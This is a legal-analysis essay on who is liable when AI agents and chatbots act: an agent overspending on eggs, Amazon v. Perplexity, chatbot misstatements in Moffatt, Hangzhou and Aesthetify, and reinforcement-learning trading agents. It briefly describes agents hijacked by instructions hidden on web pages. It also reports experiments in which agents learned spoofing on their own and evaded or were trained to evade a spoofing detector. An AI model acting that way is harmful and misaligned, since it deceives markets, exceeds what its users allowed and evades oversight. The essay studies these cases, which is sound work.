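In 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that OpenAI's agent had bought a dozen eggs for $31 when he had asked it only to find cheap ones.

A consumer in this position might look to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits losses from unauthorised transfers from a bank account. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. But the act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer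 allowed.

The shopping agent falls outside the protection on almost any reading. The consumer initiated the payment if the agent is a tool, and had supplied the card details if the company behind the agent initiated it. The consumer also received the eggs. A person whose human assistant overspends has no protection against the bank either, so this is not a gap under the employee test. But that person could demand the money back from the assistant, whereas the software has no money and its maker's terms of service may limit what the maker owes.

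The law is less settled when an agent is hijacked. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and the agent obeys them and sends the criminal money. The consumer gets nothing, and a person without authority has arguably caused the transfer, so this seems like the theft the act was written for. The bank could answer that the criminal never had the consumer's card or password, and that the consumer willingly gave them to the agent that made the payment. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

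### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may also refuse to deal with software at all. The Assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. Before its release, Amazon had said that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to add a label to the Assistant's traffic that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking "affirmative steps to conceal its agentic activities". Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

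In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's password-protected pages. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit soon paused the order (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4.

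The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that Perplexity's Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The technical design mattered a great deal. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals, and it thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak.

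Perplexity won by arguing that its software was not a person and that it had not entered the store itself, which puts the case on the third rung of the ladder of evidence. The employee test also points to a gap, because Perplexity would have had a much harder time denying access if it had paid staff to log into customers' accounts from its own office after Amazon had refused. But it is far from clear that Congress meant an anti-hacking law to stop people from getting help with shopping in their own accounts. McCarthy, who had called the first ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed its reversal.

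The ruling gives developers a reason to route an agent's actions through the customer's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that agents that don't do this carry more legal risk, and that the court might treat a more autonomous agent differently. Nobody has shown that Perplexity chose its design for legal reasons. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's article, asks whether the ruling leaves users exposed to legal risk instead of Perplexity. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, so the maker of a tool can still lose in court.

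On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August decision concerned only a temporary order, so the lawsuit continues in the trial court. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) describes the complaint as based on contract law rather than hacking law, a route the Ninth Circuit had expressly left open.

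Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, accusing it of shopping without identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment details. Muse's users now see a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Because Amazon relies on the customer's agreement, it does not have to show that Muse agreed to anything. But any breach of those conditions is primarily the customer's, and a shop has little wish to sue its customers.

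## Can a company disown what its chatbot told a customer?

A customer-service chatbot usually answers a question about a price, a refund or a qualification, and the customer acts on the answer. It seldom makes a contract on its own. If the answer is wrong, the complaint is about a false statement. Some laws on false statements apply whatever the company knew, some apply only if it was careless, and some apply only if it knew the statement was false.

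### A refund after a funeral

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied, in an answer quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after the trip.

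Moffatt bought the flight and, five days later, a return flight, paying 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17, and Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, decided the case on written evidence. He treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

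- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was inaccurate, as the airline's own page showed.
- Air Canada was negligent. It told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on the linked page, but did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
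- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers. It described the terms but never gave the tribunal the text, so Rivers held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. He calculated that both flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference from the fare paid, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

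The finding of negligence has little support. The chatbot gave a wrong answer and the airline offered no evidence of its precautions, but Rivers did not identify a careless person or a step the airline should have taken. A company with good testing records could have contested this element.

### What Air Canada argued

*Moffatt* is famous for an argument that Air Canada may never have made. In paragraph 27 of the decision, Rivers first reports the airline's position that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. He notes that the airline did not explain why, then writes, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". He calls this "a remarkable submission" and rejects it because a chatbot is just part of the airline's website.

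The words "in effect" show that the separate-entity argument is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position. Many summaries omit them. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), for example, lists "a claim that its chatbot is a discrete legal person" among the airline's arguments.

The position that Rivers reports covers human staff as well as software. Airlines' conditions of carriage commonly provide that no agent, servant or representative may change the terms, and the employee who wrote Air Canada's submission may have been paraphrasing such a clause. Air Canada did plead that it was not responsible for its chatbot, which nominally puts the case on the third rung of the ladder of evidence. But if it thought it could disown a call-centre worker in the same way, it was not exploiting a legal gap that exists only when software replaces people.

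The decision also does not bind courts or even the tribunal's own members. Neither side had a lawyer, the airline left out its best evidence, and less than $1,000 was at stake. *Moffatt* is a sensible example of how an adjudicator may reason, and later courts have reasoned in much the same way, but lawyers cite it far more often than its low rank warrants.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes in China, let a company disown its chatbot's words in a ruling that became public in January 2026. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026), a report from the newspaper of China's courts, describes the case. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. It gave wrong information about a campus, repeated that the campus existed when Liang objected, and offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) if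 the information proved false. After Liang pasted in the college's own admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the mistake and recommended a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise was not a declaration by the company, for four reasons. AI is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions. Neither general social expectations nor trade custom made it reasonable to trust a randomly generated promise. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output.

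Liang's other claim, for harm caused by the false information, also failed. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It found that the company had taken enough care by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and by adopting a common method for improving accuracy, in which the system retrieves relevant documents before it answers. Liang also had no evidence of a missed application or any other loss. Neither side appealed.

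This result can be reconciled with *Moffatt*. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund policy to a customer, whereas the Hangzhou chatbot answered questions about anything and made an offer that no sensible user would take for company policy. The outcome also reveals no gap under the employee test. A human helpdesk worker who promised a stranger 100,000 yuan if an answer turned out to be wrong would probably not have bound the company either, since nobody could reasonably think the worker had that authority.

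The reasoning is more troubling than the outcome. The second, third and fourth reasons depend on the facts and would mostly favour a customer of a shop that had set up a chatbot to quote prices. But the first reason, that software can never convey a company's intentions because it is not a person, applies whatever the facts are, so a shop could use the same argument about its own service bot.

Chinese businesses are already disowning their chatbots' promises. 钟 (2026), in the state radio report *AI客服“已读乱回”，责任该谁担？*, describes complaints that the China Consumers Association received in the first half of 2026. Service bots had made clear promises about fees, discounts and returns, which the businesses then refused to honour, saying that "AI answers do not represent the company's position" or that generated content "has no legal effect". In one case, a second-hand car app's official bot told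 a buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included the ownership transfer fee. After the buyer had paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, the sales staff demanded another 1,000 yuan for the transfer.

The association separates general chatbots, whose answers are only for reference, from bots that a business uses to serve its customers. An expert in the report says that answers on a company's official channels represent the company, whether a person or a bot wrote them.

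These refusals are better evidence of exploitation than anything in *Moffatt*, because the businesses relied on the fact that a machine had spoken. The report shows them doing this with customers, but not in court. Refusing customers directly may work better for them than arguing the point in court, since few people will sue over 1,000 yuan.

### An autonomy defence in a German court

A German company did bring the argument to court. Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, is run by two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has that qualification, and the two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. A consumer association sued for an order to stop such statements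 and for €260 in costs.

According to the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Aesthetify argued that its chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind them. The company said nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also argued that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own texts, which did not contain the chatbot's claim, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes.

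In May 2026 the court rejected every point and treated the chatbot as a technical tool, not a third party. Under German unfair competition law, a company's conduct includes what it does by automated means, and the Federal Court of Justice had already applied a similar principle in 2021 to software that generated legal documents. Humans had decided to put the chatbot on the website, even though none had decided on the particular answer. The company also had enough control over the chatbot, as it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist".

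Blocking one word after a complaint is much easier than foreseeing every false answer, so the repair is weaker proof of control than the court suggests. But the court's main ruling did not rely on foresight. The court added that, even if liability had depended on a lack of care, a clinic should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications.

This fully counts as third-rung evidence, because a deployer argued in court that no human had acted. The argument failed, but according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026, and the Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

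### Rules that ignore what anyone knew

Aesthetify lost because liability under European consumer law depends on the effect on the customer. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchasing decision. The Court of Justice applied this strictly in 2015 to UPC, a Hungarian cable company whose staff had given one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, which cost the subscriber about €18. The court held that it did not matter that the error was unintentional, that it affected only one person or that the subscriber could have found the right date elsewhere. Under that ruling, Air Canada's link to the correct page would not have been a defence.

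The main American rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, works similarly. It bans deceptive practices in commerce. The commission has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive or was careless.

State of mind matters again when it comes to penalties. The commission can obtain a civil penalty for a breach of one of its rules only if the company had actual or fairly implied knowledge. The Hamm court likewise ordered Aesthetify to stop without finding fault, but any later fine, of up to €250,000 per breach, requires a culpable violation. A company that doesn't notice its bot misleading customers can therefore be ordered to stop, at little cost, but faces heavier sanctions only once somebody there knows.

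Customers cannot sue under the federal act, so they depend on state consumer statutes. Most of these require no intent to deceive, but Colorado's bans many of its listed practices only if the business acts knowingly or recklessly. Negligent misrepresentation, the claim in *Moffatt*, requires carelessness. Common-law fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. An airline employee who invented a refund policy to sell a ticket would commit fraud, but a chatbot that did the same would leave the customer with a weaker claim.

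American courts have had little chance to decide how these rules apply. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026) found no decided American case like the Canadian and German ones. It reads those two cases as a sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites, and notes that a California statute already bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The prediction is plausible for Europe, but it rests on only two cases, and *Moffatt* formally required negligence.

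### Defamation looks for a human who knew

A chatbot can also make false statements about someone who is not its customer. Mark Walters, an American radio host who advocates gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT said he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked it in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

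In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, on three independent grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings. It also found that Walters could not prove fault, and that he had suffered no loss and was not entitled to other damages.

The court's reasoning on fault shows how defamation law presupposes a human. Because the court considered Walters a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The US Supreme Court held in 1964 that this state of mind must belong to the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl read it. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system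 that it knew would sometimes invent things. The court replied that this would be liability without fault, and that he had not shown that OpenAI did anything careless. OpenAI had evidence of its work to reduce errors, and Walters offered no standard that OpenAI had failed to meet.

A newspaper whose reporter made up the same accusation would have been liable, so under the employee test the actual malice rule has a gap. The case does not show how much the gap matters, because Walters would have lost on the other two grounds anyway.

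Complaining to the company can supply the missing knowledge, and makes it much harder for the company to plead that nobody knew. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and said that the claim kept appearing after he had complained. No court ruled on the point because Meta settled in August 2025, taking Starbuck on as an adviser on bias in its AI.

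China's Supreme People's Court made this a general rule in September 2026, when it issued guidance on AI disputes that makes fault the default test. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the guidance is not legislation but guides judges in applying existing law. Under the text in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), a chatbot provider is liable for automatically generated content that damages a person's reputation if it does not act promptly after the victim notifies it. This works well when a chatbot keeps repeating a false claim, but not when the damage is done before the victim hears of it. Chinese courts have not always excused providers. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) contrasts the Hangzhou ruling with a case in which a court held a provider liable because its AI had invented a criminal charge.

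### Whether disclaimers succeed where "separate entity" failed

Almost every chatbot now carries a notice that it can make mistakes. A company that points to this notice accepts that the words came from its system but denies that anyone should have relied on them, which is a more modest position than the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The notice helps the company when the claimant has to prove reasonable reliance, a factual statement or carelessness. It helped OpenAI argue that its chatbot's output was not a factual statement, and it helped the Hangzhou company argue that it had not been careless.

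Both of those were general-purpose chatbots. A warning makes sense on a system that answers questions about any college or lawsuit, because its owner cannot check every answer and users can look elsewhere. It makes less sense on an airline's own website, where customers are asking about that airline's rules. The Hamm court made this point, observing that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected patients to distrust the answers. It also found that many consumers trust machines more than people.

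A disclaimer could still have changed the outcome of *Moffatt*. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. A prominent notice beside the answer, telling customers to confirm refund rules on the linked page, would have given Moffatt one. No court seems to have decided whether such a notice defeats a customer's claim about the company's own prices or policies.

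Disclaimers give a company little protection under rules that look only at misleading effects. The Federal Trade Commission judges the overall impression a customer receives, and a general warning at the foot of a chat window will seldom undo a confident answer about a specific fee. In the EU, the *UPC* ruling makes it irrelevant that the customer could have checked the answer. Any contract term that limits a seller's duty to honour commitments "undertaken by his agents" is also suspect under EU law on unfair terms. A seller might argue that software is not an agent, which was the Hangzhou court's first reason in a different context, but a national court that follows Hamm would probably regard the commitment as the seller's own.

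A company that wants to avoid liability for its chatbot's mistakes may get more protection from a contract term than from a warning. Air Canada never produced its tariff, so *Moffatt* leaves open whether a clause denying staff and software any power to vary the fare rules would have worked. Such clauses existed long before chatbots and also protect companies from their human employees' mistakes. The cheapest method is still to refuse the claim. The customer in *Moffatt* needed fifteen months to recover $650.88, and most people with a claim of that size would have given up.

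## Can a trading algorithm manipulate a market if nobody intended it to?

A trader can mislead others just by placing orders, because every order on an exchange signals that somebody wants to buy or sell at a certain price, and other traders react to it. Market manipulation means distorting a price, or the apparent supply and demand behind it, so that others trade on false information. In spoofing, a common form of manipulation, a trader places orders they mean to cancel, waits for the market to react and profits from the price movement.

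American law mostly defines manipulation by the trader's guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives, has banned spoofing since 2010 and defines it as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before execution. For shares, Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bans trading that moves a price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) of the same act bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" without mentioning intent, but the Supreme Court has defined manipulation as practices "intended to mislead investors", a definition that appears in White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014).

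Recklessness is enough under some of these rules. Federal appeals courts accept it under Section 10(b). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has an anti-fraud rule that covers anyone who acts "intentionally or recklessly". The spoofing ban is narrower, and *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes CFTC guidance that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation".

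Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the act of any "official, agent, or other person" working for a company within the scope of their job counts as the company's own. So a firm is liable for a trader's spoofing even if its managers knew nothing about it. If a program replaces the trader, the firm still places the orders, but there may be no person whose intent the law can attribute to the firm.

### The same orders from three traders

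Suppose corn futures trade at about $3.05 a bushel, and each contract covers 5,000 bushels. Other traders have offered to buy 110 contracts and to sell 100. A trader bids for 5 contracts at $3.02, then offers to sell 300.

| Price per bushel | Contracts others want to buy | Contracts for sale before | Contracts for sale after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.06 | – | 60 | 210 |
| $3.05 | – | 40 | 190 |
| $3.04 | 50 | – | – |
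| $3.03 | 60 | – | – |

The book now shows four times as much supply as before. Trading programs that read the order book predict that the price will fall. They withdraw their bids at $3.04 and $3.03, and one of them sells the trader 5 contracts at $3.02. The trader then cancels the 300 offers. Buying at $3.02 instead of $3.05 saves the trader three cents on each of 25,000 bushels, or $750. The whole sequence can take less than a second.

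A trader who offers to sell 300 contracts without ever wanting to sell them, and plans from the start to cancel, commits a crime. A grain dealer can lawfully send the same messages if he really wants to sell 300 contracts, fills a small customer's purchase on the side, and withdraws the offers because the price has dropped too far. In a third case, a program sends the messages because it has learned by trial and error that this sequence makes money, and nobody at the firm told it to or noticed. The exchange receives the same orders in all three cases, and the other traders lose the same amount.

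The law can't just ban cancelling orders. According to the defence in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the leading spoofing case, high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), writing for a federal appeals court, explained why some types of order that are often cancelled are legal. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is cancelled unless somebody fills it completely at once, but the trader who places it wants it to be filled, unlike a spoofer.

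### How investigators found the intention behind the code

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs from a developer, Jeremiah Park, and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. In each round, the programs placed large orders to move the price in one direction, traded at the new price, and then did the same in the other direction. In one round, Coscia sold five copper contracts at a price that his own large buy orders had pushed up. He then placed sell orders for 184 contracts, bought five contracts back at the lower price that followed, and cancelled the sell orders, all in about two-thirds of a second. He did this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

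Michael Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and some people did. The jury convicted him, and in 2017 the appeals court upheld the conviction and the three-year sentence. His trading records were strong evidence against him. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were matched with a counterparty, against 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His program cancelled the large orders after a set time, when one was partly filled, or when the small order was complete.

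Park gave the most direct evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. At the oral argument, Ripple called this testimony critical, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

A program that learned the same strategy would produce similar statistics, but there would be no witness like Park, because nobody would have had to describe the strategy to anyone. A prosecutor could still prove intention. The court held that circumstantial evidence can establish it, and counted the program's cancellation rules as such evidence. The same kind of evidence could be used against a manager who had studied what a learned program did and kept it running.

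Internal messages were also evidence of intent in the case of Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm. At the end of each trading day, Nasdaq holds an auction to match the remaining orders and set the closing price. If too many people wanted to sell a stock at the close, Athena offered to buy the excess at the closing price. Its program, code-named Gravy, then sold the same stock heavily in the last two seconds, which pushed the closing price down and made Athena's purchase cheaper. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) found that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009 and accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in those final seconds. In e-mails, staff called this "owning the game". According to White & Case, the SEC relied on numerous e-mails to show that the firm knew what it was doing and meant to move closing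 prices. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Prosecutors had less success against the maker of a trading tool. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. A "back-of-the-book" function kept Sarao's large orders last in line so that he could cancel them before anyone filled them. LexBlog reports that Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and made more than $1 million with it. Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

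Thakkar had not traded, and he argued that the program had lawful uses, such as custom fill-or-kill orders on exchanges that did not offer them (Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*). The judge threw out the conspiracy charge during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury then deadlocked on the remaining charges, ten to two for acquittal, and the government decided not to retry him (Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019). In 2020 the CFTC agreed to drop its civil case against Thakkar, while his company accepted an order to pay $72,600 (Rosen 2020), three times its fee.

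The Thakkar case suggests how hard it would be to convict the supplier of a general-purpose learning system. Thakkar had built a specific function for a customer who was spoofing, and the customer testified at the trial. A company that sells software for maximising trading profits would know much less about what its customers do with it.

Prosecutors can also charge spoofing as fraud. In August 2025, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, the same appeals court rejected the argument that spoof orders do not misrepresent an essential part of the bargain (Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*). But fraud requires intent to defraud, so prosecutors can't use this charge if nobody had that intent.

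### Knight Capital and the duty to control a machine

American regulators already have one rule for trading programs that applies regardless of intent. They applied it after a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, ran out of control for 45 minutes on August 1, 2012.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the last one, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of the code that counted completed orders, so the old function no longer stopped once an order was filled. The eighth server sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades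 in 154 stocks.

Knight Capital's trades distorted prices as much as many manipulators do. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Nobody intended this, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The SEC charged Knight with violating the market access rule of 2010, not with manipulation. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check new code and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

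This rule looks like a good model for learning systems, because a regulator needs only to examine the firm's precautions. But it applies to brokers and dealers, not to everyone who writes a trading program. It requires controls that ensure compliance with other rules, so if unintentional spoofing breaks none of them, a broker could argue that its compliance controls don't have to catch it. The rule's wider requirement to manage "financial, regulatory, and other risks" might defeat that argument, though the Knight case didn't test this.

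### What learning agents do in simulated markets

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns to repeat the actions that scored best. A firm can use profit as the score without telling the program how to earn it.

Byrd tested whether such a program would discover spoofing by itself. The simulated market had 500 traders who bid randomly around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price strayed from their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted price movements from the order book. The learning agent could buy immediately, place buy orders slightly below the market, refresh or cancel those orders, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its profit, less a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd also trained a separate program to score sequences of twenty actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

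| Trading program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Fast traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent with every action | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| The same agent, steered away from spoofing | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

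The unrestricted agent learned to spoof on its own after ten simulated days of training, and for most order sizes it earned more than the spoofing strategies Byrd had written by hand. Byrd concludes that a well-meaning developer could produce a spoofing program by accident.

In the last row, Byrd used the detector to make actions that resembled spoofing less likely, and counts the result as a success. But the steered agent still made about 42 times as much as the honest strategy, and the fast traders still lost about 50 times as much to it as to the honest strategy. The agent may therefore have found a form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can stop only the behaviour that the detector can detect.

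Byrd also gave the agent every move that spoofing needs and put it among traders who could be fooled by decoy orders and did not learn from their losses. Real firms would presumably fix a program that kept losing money this way, although Coscia's decoys did fool some for a while. A witness from one firm said the firm had lost $10,000 in an hour of trading with him. Nasdaq order data suggest that conditions on a real exchange can favour an algorithm that learns to spoof, and that two market-making algorithms could learn to coordinate their spoofing.

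A more recent experiment needed no fake orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which each purchase permanently raises the price and each sale lowers it, but large trades move it only slightly more than small ones. In their setup, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Buying in many small steps can therefore push the price up by more than one large sale pushes it down. A trader who uses this simple pump-and-dump, with trades small enough to limit costs, can end with a profit and no shares.

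When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable strategies of this kind even with little training data. It beat a conventional method that used the correct formula for price movements but had to estimate the numbers in it. With high volatility, neither method found such a strategy because random movements drowned out the effect, and with low volatility, the conventional method did better. But the agent had to begin and end each run with no shares, and on average the simulated price moved only in response to its own trades, so manipulation was the only way it could expect to make money. The experiment is good evidence that a learning program can find manipulative strategies, but weak evidence that it would choose them over honest ones.

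Several similar results also depended on the researchers' help. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and others supplied spoofing as a ready-made action, so the program learned only when to use it. By contrast, a program that evolved by trial and error in a 2020 study by Mizuta discovered a pump-and-dump among simulated traders who followed trends. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making. According to Byrd, that system was adversarial, with one program learning to escape detection while another learned to detect it, so the researchers had asked for the disguise.

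AI agents built on language models can talk to other traders as well as trade, which gives them another way to manipulate a market. In the simulated market of *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), agents launched an asset, promoted it and then sold their holdings, following a pattern the researchers had laid out. A safety check on transactions intervened most often in these schemes, but it let most of the suspicious events through and did not cover the agents' messages.

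These simulations can't show how often a firm's program would learn to manipulate a real market. The result depends on the actions that developers allow, the other strategies that make money, and the opponents' skill. Exchanges also watch for spoofing, and the firm's own traders may notice odd behaviour. Simulations are better at showing which precautions matter. In Byrd's simulated market, an agent that couldn't cancel orders never learned to spoof.

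### Do intent rules reward hiding behind an algorithm?

*Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021) argues that the law gives would-be manipulators a reason to use algorithms "to cloak their misdeeds". Liability depends on scienter, which an algorithm cannot legally have, and finding the intention of the human behind it can be almost impossible except in the most egregious cases. Fletcher proposes dropping the scienter requirement and focusing on the harm the algorithm does to the market.

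Yesha Yadav, another law professor, had similarly argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent rules miss programs that act in ways their makers did not foresee. But she doubted the alternatives, because carelessness is hard to define in a business where small errors are routine, and liability without fault could punish ordinary trading.

Byrd's results quantify the incentive to let an agent learn to spoof. A firm that tells its traders to spoof risks prison sentences, but it might earn the same money by rewarding an agent for profit, letting it cancel orders and not asking how it trades. If investigators asked who intended the spoofing, the firm might then be able to answer honestly that nobody did.

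The American cases do not yet support Fletcher. Coscia and Athena used algorithms, which made them easier to catch, since Coscia had to explain the scheme to a programmer and Athena's staff discussed theirs by e-mail. But both cases involved code that people had written to manipulate the market, and they are cases in which regulators found proof, so they exclude any schemes that were successfully concealed.

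Recklessness can sometimes be enough for liability even if nobody intended manipulation. If tests show that an agent spoofs and the firm runs it anyway, the firm has at least taken an obvious risk, which is enough under Section 10(b) and the CFTC's anti-fraud rule. The CFTC used that rule alongside the spoofing ban in its 2015 case against the Chicago trader Igor Oystacher. As experiments like Byrd's become better known, professional trading firms will also find it harder to claim that they were unaware of the danger. A firm that avoided running the tests would raise the separate problem of deliberate ignorance.

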